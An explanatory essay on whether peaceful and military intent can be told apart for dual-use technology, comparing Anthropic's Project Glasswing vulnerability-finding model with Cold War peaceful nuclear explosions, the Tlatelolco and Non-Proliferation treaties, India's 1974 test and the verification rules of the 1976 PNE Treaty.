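# Can civilian and military intent be told apart in frontier AI development?

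## What is being claimed when a dangerous capability is called civilian?

A benign-purpose claim is an assertion by a state, developer or user that a capability able to do great harm serves a peaceful end, often described as civilian, defensive or scientific. Such claims matter in arms control, export licensing and, more recently, AI regulation, because most of the technologies involved are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Whether anyone can check a claim depends on exactly what the claimant has asserted and what an outsider can observe.

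In 1958 a scientific team chose Cape Thompson, on the north-west coast of Alaska, as a site for excavating a harbour with a series of nuclear explosions. The plan, Project Chariot, was part of the Plowshare Program, which the US Atomic Energy Commission had created a year earlier to study peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy, the commission and other agencies carried out more than 40 environmental studies of the area before public opposition led the commission to cancel the work. It also says that no nuclear device reached the site. Although the planners wanted to build a harbour, explosives capable of digging one could also be used as weapons. A peaceful nuclear explosion, meaning one set off for a civilian purpose such as digging or stimulating a gas field, can also produce measurements that interest weapon designers.

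The second case is Project Glasswing, which the American AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic acknowledged that the abilities that make such models useful for this work also make them dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by late May. A software maintainer could use a list of unrepaired flaws to plan repairs, and an intelligence service could use the same list to break into systems.

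Mythos Preview is an example of frontier AI, which usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a piece of code, into an output. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and practice tasks through the model, scores the outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that later outputs score better. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware or train it further for a different purpose.

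### Capability, purpose, intent and use

People who argue about whether a technology is "really" civilian often confuse four things. Capability is what the technology can do. Purpose is what its makers built it for. Intent is what an actor plans to do with it, and use is what someone actually does with it.

From the start, a frontier model's capabilities can go beyond what its developer intended. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its strength in cybersecurity to its broader skill, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its vulnerabilities. A developer who wanted only a good programming assistant could end up with much the same capability.

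A facility's use can also diverge from its original purpose without anyone having lied. After the commission gave up on the Alaskan harbour in 1962, it transferred the site to the Naval Arctic Research Laboratory, and the US Navy used the buildings and airstrip as a logistics base until 1970. Nothing sinister followed, but about a year after the project stopped, the military was using a facility that civilian planners had built for another purpose.

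Evidence of how a model is used differs from a statement of its purpose. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and found that firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. That fits the defensive purpose Anthropic had announced. However, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, could find only 217 Glasswing vulnerabilities that had been fixed after seven months, out of thousands reported. A developer's defensive purpose can therefore be sincere even while many known flaws remain unfixed. Disclosure data also cannot reveal flaws that their finders kept secret.

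Intent is the hardest of the four to pin down, partly because it is conditional. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes a state's goals, its ultimate ends, from its intentions, the actions it will take under given incentives and constraints. A government's intentions can therefore change with its circumstances even if its goals stay the same. Yoder's main example is a rising power. While it is weak, it has reason to cooperate with stronger states whatever its goals, because open hostility would invite them to hold it back. That reason fades as it grows stronger.

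A truthful statement of present intent does not determine how a capability will be used later. "We will use this only for defence" may accurately describe what the speakers plan today, in the conditions they expect. But new leaders may take office, the same leaders may change their minds, or a rival's breakthrough may make restraint look reckless. The capability will still exist if that happens, and model weights may also have spread to people who never made the promise.

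### Who makes the claim, and what evidence bears on it

A state that calls a programme civilian is claiming, for example, that a plant enriches uranium for power stations or that a laboratory works on vaccines. Outsiders can compare the claim with the size and layout of the facilities, the quantities of material, the source of the budget and the civilian demand the programme supposedly serves. If a country has a large fuel plant but no reactors, official assurances will not remove doubts about the plant's purpose. Inspectors may add much more evidence if the state lets them in.

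When a company claims that a model is civilian, the evidence could include the training data, the tasks on which the developer rewarded the model, capability test results, customer contracts and records of use. For a general-purpose system, the training record may reveal little about intent, because ordinary coding practice is enough to make a model skilled at finding software flaws. The company's decisions about access are probably more informative, because they affect who can use the model and for what. Even so, the company can vouch only for what it controls, and its customers, its government or a thief may intend to use the model differently.

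A user often makes a claim about a request in one sentence typed to a model, such as that the server is theirs or the question is for a class. Whether the claim is true depends on who the user is, who employs them, what they asked earlier, whether the software's owner gave permission, and what they do with the answer. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. The search took six hours. Otto had a good purpose and reported the flaw, but a criminal could have typed the same requests to find it.

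Anthropic has moved towards checking the user. In October 2026, it merged Glasswing and its verification programme for cybersecurity users into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A company's claim about its model then depends partly on many smaller claims by users, each of which someone has to believe or check.

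### Can outsiders know a state's intentions?

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether states can judge one another's intentions, mostly in the context of war and peace between great powers. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato is a leading sceptic. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends.

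Rosato set out the argument in a policy brief the following year, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in open democracies, only a handful of people know the state's plans for using force, and they can lie if pressed. Observers therefore rely on indirect evidence, all of which Rosato finds inadequate. Historians with access to the archives still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination. Knowing the answer would not tell us their plans, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating a rival. Shared ideology is also an unreliable guide, since on Rosato's reading Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. A state's choice of weapons does not help much either. Delegates at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree which arms were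 offensive and which defensive. Appearances can also mislead, because aggressors have reason to look peaceful and peaceful states sometimes have reason to look aggressive. Even if an observer did establish a rival's present intentions, they could still change.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Charles Glaser had long maintained that states learn about one another's motives and act on what they learn. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), he pointed out that Western Europe and Japan had not armed or allied against the United States despite its enormous power. He thought the power gap only partly explained this. A united Europe would have had the resources to oppose the United States, and the gap would probably not have deterred it if it had believed that America meant to control it. In Glaser's view,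 Europe had concluded that America had no such aim.

A state's claim to be peaceful reveals little, since a hostile state would say the same. An action is informative when a dishonest actor would lose too much by copying it. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

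A game described in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates the logic. Two players each choose twice whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 for defecting while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, those two rewards are reversed. Both types get 0 if both players defect, and lose 1 if they cooperate while the other defects. The stakes are lower in the first round than in the second.

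Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is benign, the first of two rounds has half the stakes of the second, and everyone takes an opening move of cooperation as the mark of a benign player. Over the two rounds, a benign player can expect 0.2 points from opening with cooperation and 0.1 from opening with defection. A hostile player can expect 0.1 from cooperating first and 0.2 from defecting at once. Each type does best by acting in character, so the opening move reveals which type a player is. At this level of trust, the result holds when the first round's stakes are between 40 and about 67 per cent of the second's. Below that range hostile players do better by pretending to be benign, and above it cooperation is too risky for benign players. If trust falls to one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent, though in Kydd's model it never quite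 disappears.

When Yoder and Haynes ran the game in a laboratory, benign players recognised each other best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the theory. Many benign pairs still competed, and low initial trust did more harm than the theory predicted.

The disagreement is partly about how much certainty is needed. Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident about a rival's plans years ahead, and by that standard the sceptical case is strong. An inspector or a licensing officer usually asks a narrower question, such as whether this plant is making weapons material this year, and evidence that only shifts the odds may be enough to act on.

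Dual-use technology makes even the narrower question difficult. A state can signal restraint by buying only defensive weapons, but Yoder notes that this works only if observers can tell them from offensive ones. With the leading weapons of an era, they often can't. The same problem applies to telling civilian uses from military ones, which arms control scholars call distinguishability. They consider it alongside integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and therefore how much an inspection would reveal about other matters. A model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack, so a state that builds one "for defence" hasn't given up any capability that a hostile state would want.

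Other signals may be available. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have applied the idea to AI. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends pledges that will hurt a government politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, though this works only if somebody notices the breach.

### Four kinds of rule

Anyone who writes a rule for a dangerous technology has to decide how much should hang on purpose.

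Under a purpose test, whether an item or act is lawful depends on what it is for. For example, a cook may carry a knife through town to work, but someone on the way to a fight may not carry the same knife.

Under an objective test, officials judge purpose from observable features such as design, quantity, location or conduct, and set aside what the actor says. A customs officer who finds 20,000 cigarettes in a van treats them as goods for sale, even if the driver says they are for personal use.

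A purpose-blind limit sets the same ceiling for civilian and military activity, so calling an activity civilian brings no advantage. A speed limit, for example, applies to drivers regardless of why they are driving.

A category ban prohibits a whole class of activity, whatever its purpose. For example, passengers may not take petrol on board an aircraft, even if they only want it for a camping stove.

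The choice among these rules largely determines who is burdened when intent is in doubt. A purpose test leaves honest users free, but the enforcer has to find out what people mean to do, and Rosato's objections apply most strongly there. An objective test relies instead on features an inspector can see or count. It works as long as those features are hard to fake, and a patient cheat will study them. A purpose-blind limit requires the enforcer only to take a measurement, though somebody must first find a quantity that tracks the danger and set the limit low enough to matter. A category ban can be even simpler to enforce where the activity is easy to detect, but it most burdens people who were telling the truth about their purpose. A ban on all nuclear explosions would have stopped Project Chariot however sincere its planners were, and a ban on models that find software flaws would take them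 away from the maintainers who fix those flaws.

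## Why did the label "peaceful" fail for nuclear explosions?

A ban on all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, took until the 1990s to negotiate. Before that, governments on both sides of the Cold War treated "peaceful" as a meaningful description of an explosion. They spent large sums on peaceful explosions and tried to write treaties that distinguished them from military ones.

### Canals, gas fields and burning wells

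Advocates of peaceful nuclear explosions had a serious case. A thermonuclear device uses a small fission explosion to set off the fusion of light elements. The fusion fuel was fairly cheap and left almost no long-lived radioactive waste, so designers in the 1950s expected both the cost and the radioactivity of a blast of a given size to fall about tenfold. Nordyke (1998), a former centre director at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory behind Plowshare, explains this reasoning in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*. If one explosion could move as much rock as months of digging, canals and harbours that had been too expensive to build might become affordable. Soviet planners later estimated that nuclear excavation would cut the cost of a canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers to a half or a third.

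According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests between December 1961 and May 1973. Many of them only tried out new explosives. In the largest digging experiment, Sedan, engineers set off a 104-kiloton device (equivalent to 104,000 tons of TNT) about 194 metres under the Nevada desert in July 1962 to learn whether such blasts could excavate harbours and canals. Planners then turned to a sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal, which a presidential commission studied until 1970 but nobody built.

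Extracting natural gas looked more promising, and gas companies joined in. In three experiments in New Mexico and Colorado, nuclear explosions cracked dense rock so that gas could flow out, and the wells produced significantly more than conventional ones nearby. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Although engineers calculated that customers would receive less than one per cent of the natural background dose, the public did not want radioactive gas at any dose. Investment had reached about $82 million by 1974, and the U.S. Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of it. Non-nuclear methods of fracturing rock were also becoming available, and the programme closed in the mid-1970s.

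The Soviet programme was far larger, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. It opened in January 1965 with Chagan, a 140-kiloton blast in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan. The crater was 408 metres across and 100 metres deep, close to the size of Sedan's. Spring meltwater filled it, and farmers were still watering cattle there in the 1990s. About a fifth of the blast's radioactive products escaped into the air. Soviet officials said arid regions needed more than 50 such reservoirs, but never built them.

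The most striking success was at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, where drillers had lost control of a gas well in December 1963. The well burned for nearly three years, wasting more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. In September 1966, engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, lowered a 30-kiloton device to a depth of some 1,500 metres and fired it. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

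| Soviet use | Explosions | Outcome, as Nordyke reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the deep crust with seismic waves | 39 | Geophysicists still used the data in the 1990s |
| Underground storage cavities | 25 | Many still held gas condensate; others flooded |
| Stimulating oil and gas fields | 21 | Oil output up by about 40–80% where results are known |
| Reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 | One reservoir in use; the canal never built |
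| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four sealed, one failure |
| Heavy elements, waste disposal and other uses | 22 | Little demand for more |

Most of these results come from the ministries that ran the programme, which had a strong incentive to report success. Repeat orders are probably better evidence. Geologists requested 39 explosions, whereas the coal industry tried one to prevent gas bursts in a mine and never asked for another. A few applications seem to have benefited the Soviet economy, though without transforming landscapes as enthusiasts had described. The United States got almost no economic return.

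### What went down the hole

A peaceful nuclear explosive works by the same physics as a nuclear weapon. Both have a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In an implosion design, chemical explosives squeeze the core until a chain reaction runs away, with each splitting nucleus releasing neutrons that split others. A thermonuclear device uses the energy of that first stage to compress and ignite a second stage of fusion fuel. The Chagan device, which was detonated under a riverbed, worked this way. Its fission stage yielded about 5 to 7 kilotons, and its total yield was roughly nine times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

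The US Atomic Energy Commission first placed Plowshare in its Division of Military Application and kept the work secret because peaceful devices and weapons were so similar in design. A chief weapons designer headed the Soviet programme. A US Department of Energy fact sheet describes Plowshare's Sedan explosion as a test of excavation "using nuclear weapons".

Peaceful explosions also produced the same data as weapons tests. After trying a new design, a weapons laboratory mainly wants to know whether it worked. Nordyke explains that the final yield, or an analysis of microscopic debris, could be enough to confirm many new ideas, but only for the device's designers. Observers without the drawings would learn very little. The designers could therefore learn what they needed even if observers banned every measuring instrument at the site.

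Peaceful nuclear explosives did differ from weapons, for genuine civilian reasons. For excavation, American designers used nine tests to reduce the share of energy that came from fission, until each device would release fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion produces. For gas wells, they built an explosive less than 20 centimetres wide that produced very little tritium. A Soviet device for sealing wells was 24 centimetres wide and about three metres long, and could survive high pressure and temperatures above 100°C.

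The design differences between peaceful nuclear devices and weapons did not help inspectors, for two reasons. Making a device cleaner, slimmer or tougher teaches its designers things that they can apply to weapons. The differences were also mostly inside a sealed case, so someone had to open the device to confirm that it was what its owner said, and would then see some of the owner's most closely guarded secrets.

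Negotiators ran into this problem as early as 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on a test ban. The weapons laboratories suggested several ways to let peaceful explosions continue. Observers could watch each explosion while the host took no measurements, or each country could deposit devices in an international stockpile before the ban began. The two sides could also use each other's devices or open their own to inspection.

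In January 1959 the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, proposed using devices from the stockpile, or a new device if the other parties could examine its interior and see detailed drawings. He argued that either the explosion would use old technology and advance nobody's weapons, or everyone would share the knowledge. The reasoning was sound, but the stockpile would not have met the engineers' needs, because existing devices produced too much radioactive fallout for digging canals and clean ones still had to be developed.

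Outsiders meanwhile continued to misread explosions. When American and Japanese instruments detected radioactivity from Chagan, the US government thought it came from a weapons test that had leaked by accident, and the Soviet reply did little to clarify the matter. Between 1969 and 1970, the Soviet Union fired three large explosions on the Mangyshlak Plateau, near the Caspian Sea, saying that it was studying craters for water storage. There is no record of anyone trying to store water in them. Newspapers later reported that the real aim had been to find a site for testing megaton-sized weapons. Nordyke calls the reports unconfirmed but thinks they fit the history, since the Soviet military needed such a site and opened one elsewhere in 1972. Although he knew the yields, the depths and what happened afterwards, he still could not say for certain what the explosions had been for.

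Accusations of bad faith were just as hard to settle. In 1958 Vasiliy Emelyanov, the chief Soviet delegate at a Geneva conference on atomic energy, denounced Plowshare as a cover for continued bomb testing, but in 1965 the Soviet Union began its own programme of peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Taking intention out of the treaties

Latin American governments adopted the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, in Mexico City in February 1967. An earlier draft had defined a nuclear weapon partly by its owner's intention, so the same device might have counted as a weapon in one country but not in another.

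Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the drafting commission, explained the change to disarmament negotiators in Geneva that March. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1967), he said the commission had replaced "the subjective element of intention" with an objective definition. He expected this, together with inspections, to stop anyone from testing or making weapons under the pretext of peaceful explosions.

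Under Article 5 of the treaty, a nuclear weapon is a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has a group of characteristics suited to warlike use. This test is objective, but it could not separate peaceful explosives from weapons, because every nuclear explosive that anyone knew how to build had the characteristics of a weapon.

The drafters also kept Article 18, which allows parties to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in nuclear weapons, as long as they respect the rest of the treaty. Brazil and Argentina read this as permission to build and use their own nuclear explosives. Mexico and the United States gave more weight to the condition. They argued that every available device counted as a weapon under Article 5, so the permission would have no effect until somebody invented a nuclear explosive that fell outside that definition.

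García Robles took the second view in Geneva. He said that the ban was absolute and that the right to peaceful use depended on not breaking it. Every expert he had been able to consult thought that peaceful nuclear explosives could not yet be clearly distinguished from weapons. Even so, governments on both sides could cite the treaty's wording, because the commission had removed intention from the definition of a nuclear weapon but left the phrase "peaceful purposes" in place thirteen articles later.

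The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this difficulty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they were negotiating at the same time, by not trying to define a weapon. Article I forbids the nuclear powers from transferring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone, and Article II forbids every other party from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them. This amounted to a category ban for countries without nuclear weapons.

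The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) explained the wording to other governments. It said that the technology of peaceful devices was "essentially indistinguishable" from that of weapons, and that owners of peaceful devices could easily adapt them for military use. So even if an inspector could have proved that a government wanted to dig a canal, the government would still have owned a bomb afterward.

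In return, the nuclear powers offered to supply peaceful explosions to other countries while keeping control of the explosives. The draft of August 1967 mentioned this only in its preamble, but after pressure from Mexico and other countries the promise became Article V. Under it, other parties would receive the benefits of peaceful explosions under international observation and without discrimination. The nuclear powers would charge as little as possible for the devices and nothing for research and development.

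This was a less reliable way to separate governments that wanted a crater from those that wanted a bomb than it seemed on paper. A government interested only in a harbour had little obvious reason to insist on making the explosive itself, but governments could have other reasons for insisting, and both Brazil and India gave some.

Brazilian officials wanted to be able to make their own peaceful nuclear explosives. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, includes documents showing that they told the American secretary of state in May 1968 that the treaty would put Brazil under a technological freeze for 25 years. The Americans answered that a right to build such devices would open a loophole. That loophole would have been just as wide even if Brazil was entirely sincere.

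India objected to unequal treatment. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran its atomic energy commission and opposed an explosives programme in internal government debates, argued that either all nations should be free to design and make peaceful nuclear explosives or none should. It was a good argument, because the United States set off Gasbuggy, the first of its gas-field explosions, in December 1967, less than four months after telling the world that the technologies for peaceful explosives and weapons were essentially indistinguishable.

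The American position was more coherent than it looked, because the United States already had thousands of warheads and did not become a new nuclear power by using nuclear explosions to fracture shale. But it could still learn something about weapons from them. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a report from Livermore, gives the later American view that any peaceful use could further weapons research, so a complete test ban would have to cover all of them, as the 1996 treaty did.

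India also had a security argument. According to the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Canadian high commissioner in late 1967 that, with China and Pakistan on India's borders, she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of nuclear weapons. India refused to sign the treaty. No country ever received an explosion through the Article V service.

### "Peaceful purposes" in India

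India already had what it needed to make plutonium. Canada had provided a research reactor, CIRUS, at Trombay near Bombay, and in 1956 the United States agreed to supply the heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Some of that uranium turns into plutonium, and India had its own plant at Trombay for extracting the plutonium from the spent fuel.

Both suppliers relied largely on India's assurances. Under the American contract, signed in March 1960, the heavy water was for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The contract did not specify whether an explosion could be peaceful. The United States could hardly have ruled this out, because its Atomic Energy Commission was then preparing several peaceful explosions of its own.

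Ten years later, the United States tried to supply the missing definition. In a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi, the U.S. Department of State (1970) wrote that developing peaceful explosives amounted to developing nuclear weapons, and that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever its purpose. The United States put this to India in a formal note on 16 November 1970. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, also warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The Indian government did not accept the American interpretation, which came after India had agreed to the wording and taken delivery.

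American intelligence officers then had to judge what India would do. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that in August 1972 they put the chances that India had decided on a test, or soon would, at roughly even. They also said that India could produce a device within a few days to a year of deciding. They had a fairly clear view of India's capability but not of its intent, as Rosato would expect.

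Some better evidence did turn up in spring 1973, when John Pinajian, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative in India, noticed that officials were keeping him away from people and facilities at the Trombay research centre and suspected a coming test. The American consul in Bombay passed this on, calling it "subjective and impressionistic", and analysts did not follow it up. In January 1974 the embassy thought an early test less likely than in previous years. India's nuclear programme was a low priority for the Nixon White House, so the failure to predict the test may have been due as much to a lack of effort as to the difficulty of reading intentions.

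On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear implosion device more than a hundred metres under the Rajasthan desert. Two hours later the foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American embassy. According to *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Singh described the explosion as an experiment to keep India abreast of the technology for purposes such as mining and earth moving, and said that India remained absolutely opposed to military uses of nuclear energy. The United States replied that it did not believe anyone could distinguish between peaceful and military explosions.

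Later that day the embassy reviewed India's earlier statements for signs of deception. Indian officials had said only that studies were under way. A year earlier Gandhi had mentioned research into the ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives. Schneider (1974) wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, "We find no dissimulation here." If India had used CIRUS plutonium, as the embassy assumed, it had done what the Americans had warned it not to do, but it could still claim to have kept its promise.

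No mining or earth-moving project followed the test, which casts doubt on its stated purpose. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had directed the Trombay centre and played a leading part in building the device, told the Press Trust of India that it had been a bomb and that the test was not all that peaceful. This sounds like a confession, but he was speaking 23 years later, when many Indians wanted the country to become an open nuclear power. The National Security Archive notes that the government made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s, so an American estimate of August 1974 that a secret weapons programme was likely was wrong. The government may well have set off a device that was a bomb in every technical respect before deciding whether it wanted bombs. Even a correct judgement of India's intent in 1974 would have been a poor guide to what it later did with the knowledge.

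In August 1974 a memorandum attached to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) urged Washington to raise the heavy water with India, because other potential nuclear states were watching and silence would undermine the principle that America wanted everyone to accept. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union, which valued its friendship with India, stepped in as a supplier in Canada's place.

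In 1975 the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to coordinate their export rules, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 required governments buying sensitive nuclear goods to explicitly rule out their use in any nuclear explosive device, so buyers could no longer satisfy suppliers by calling an explosion peaceful.

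## How did the nuclear test treaties stop depending on intent?

On 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's explosion, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, slightly more than Chagan's yield, from the end of March 1976. Both countries had exceeded that limit many times in the previous decade. But Article III exempted underground explosions for peaceful purposes, and the two governments promised to negotiate a separate agreement on them.

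### A limit with a gap in it

The United States and the Soviet Union limited the yield of their nuclear tests because they could not agree on how to verify a complete ban. A 1963 treaty had already driven their tests underground, where an explosion can look like an earthquake to a distant seismometer. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House booklet of May 1976, says that the United States had spent over $300 million in ten years trying to tell the two apart. The United States still wanted on-site inspections in doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union still refused. A limit on yield was easier to check because a very large explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, leaving only its size to determine.

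Seismometers measure a test's yield only roughly, because the strength of the signal also depends on the rock's density and water content. A protocol to the treaty therefore confined weapon tests to declared sites and required each side to describe the geology there. Each side also had to disclose the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area so the other could calibrate its instruments.

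These measures would have achieved little while peaceful explosions remained exempt. A government could have tested a 500-kiloton warhead in a gas field and declared it a gas storage project. In practice, the exemption also favoured the Soviet Union, because only it still had an active programme of peaceful explosions. The US government did not ask the Senate to approve the first treaty until it had the second, which covered these explosions.

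### One limit for both

Talks on the missing agreement opened in Moscow in October 1974 and took six rounds over eighteen months. The American negotiators wanted to ensure that nobody could use a peaceful explosion to gain a weapons benefit that the first treaty ruled out. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the resulting Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes, or PNE Treaty, on 28 May 1976. It limited any individual peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as in the first treaty.

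The State Department explained this choice to America's NATO allies in a secret briefing paper, now public as the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*. The two sides had worked hard to find a way to allow larger peaceful explosions without giving weapon designers anything useful. They settled on the equal limit because "no means of making such an accommodation has been discovered". Washington had little reason to mislead its allies on this point, so the paper is good evidence that the negotiators chose equal treatment because they found no alternative. They left the question of larger peaceful explosions for an unspecified later date, and allowing them would have required an amendment.

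The new rule limited the size of explosions regardless of their purpose, which removed the reason to lie about purpose. A laboratory that wanted to test a 100-kiloton warhead could do so openly at a weapon test site, so it would gain nothing by claiming the explosion was meant to create a reservoir. The same claim would not permit a 400-kiloton test, because 400 kilotons was over the limit for reservoirs too. Neither treaty limited the number of explosions, so a laboratory did not need the claim to run more tests. This approach depended on a measurable quantity that tracked the danger, as do later proposals to limit AI by the computing power used in training.

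The two treaties had different procedures, so the negotiators still needed a way to decide which one applied to a given explosion. They chose location. Every underground nuclear explosion inside a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test, and every one outside counted as peaceful. A seismologist could therefore classify an explosion by where it happened, without knowing who had fired it or why.

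Purpose still played a part in the new treaty. Article III prohibited any explosion that did not "carry out a peaceful application", which on its face is a purpose test. An agreed statement of 13 May 1976 then excluded development testing of nuclear explosives from peaceful applications and allowed each side to do it only at its weapon test sites. Peaceful explosions also could not involve equipment or procedures that belonged only to weapons testing. This was a real concession by the engineers, because trials of new devices like those in Plowshare would now count as weapon tests even if their aim was civilian.

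Neither side could leave the PNE Treaty while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty remained in force, because leaving would have reopened the gap.

### What each side had to show

Verification was difficult mainly because any large digging project would need several charges fired almost at once, and distant seismometers would record only their total yield. The treaty defined a group explosion as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, with the charges linked by gaps of no more than 40 kilometres. A group could total up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no single charge exceeded 150.

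The negotiators required more checks for explosions with higher planned yields. The rules are in the original 1976 protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*.

| Planned total yield | What the host had to supply | What the other side could do |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Purpose, date, yield, rock type and location to within 4 km; results afterwards | Monitor from outside the country and ask for clarification |
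| Over 50 kilotons | Also the number, yield, depth, position and timing of the charges | The same |
| Over 75 kilotons | Also a detailed account of the geology | The same |
| Over 100 kilotons | Also a site map and a list of installations | Send observers, if both sides agreed that they were needed |
| Over 150 kilotons (groups only) | Also the dimensions of each hole and canister, and the filling material | Send observers by right and measure the yield of every charge |
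| Over 500 kilotons (groups only) | The same | Also install seismometers around the site |

According to the State Department's briefing paper, observers needed more powers for larger groups of charges because an oversized or undeclared charge would be easier to hide among them. Below 100 kilotons, the Americans thought their own monitoring and the host's data would be enough to show that no charge had exceeded 150 kilotons.

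Observers measured a single charge within a group by its shock wave. Before the explosion, the host's engineers lowered a sensing cable into the same hole as the charge while the observers watched. The shock wave crushed the cable progressively from the end nearest the explosion, changing its electrical properties. Observers could use the rate of change to work out how fast the wave was moving at each distance. A more powerful charge drives a faster wave through the same rock, so they could calculate the yield from the wave's speed.

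### Eight charges for a canal

Suppose Soviet engineers plan to dig a stretch of canal with a row of eight 125-kiloton charges, 200 metres apart. Each charge is within the limit for a single explosion, and the total of 1,000 kilotons is within the limit for a group. The row also satisfies the rule that a group of over 500 kilotons may include no more than five charges of 50 kilotons or less.

At least 180 days before they start placing the charges, the engineers tell the United States what the explosion is for, where it will take place and how large it will be. They later send more details about the charges and the rock. The protocol requires a depth in metres of at least 30 times the 3.4th root of the yield in kilotons, or about 124 metres for 125 kilotons.

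Up to 18 American observers may come to the site. They examine rock samples, watch the engineers lower each charge and confirm its depth. In each hole, the distance in metres from the bottom of the canister to the end of the sensing cable must be three times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which is 15 metres for a yield of 125 kilotons. A similar formula limits the time between successive charges to 25 milliseconds, so that a neighbouring charge's shock wave does not arrive early and spoil a reading.

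Suppose the engineers cheat by declaring eight charges of 125 kilotons but setting off one of 825 and seven of 25. From far away, the two sets would look much the same because both add up to 1,000 kilotons, but the cables would reveal the difference. Distances in an explosion grow roughly with the cube root of the yield. The cube roots of 125 and 216 are 5 and 6, so the shock wave from even a 216-kiloton charge would slow to a given speed about 20 per cent further out than the wave from the declared charge.

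The engineers might instead hide a ninth charge in a separate hole, where no cable would measure it. The Americans may therefore set up as many as 13 seismic stations within 15 kilometres of the charges. Stations that close have a good chance of picking out an extra explosion that distant instruments would miss.

The observers never needed to know what was inside the canisters. The protocol forbade them to look inside, seek documents about the design or examine the firing equipment. The host's staff took photographs for them on request, using instant cameras that the observers had brought. To prevent spying through the instruments, the visiting side had to send two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The host chose which set the observers would use and could keep the other for a month to examine it. In 1958 negotiators had run into difficulty because a device had to be opened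 to prove that it was peaceful. The 1976 rules avoided this problem by requiring observers to determine only how powerful the device was.

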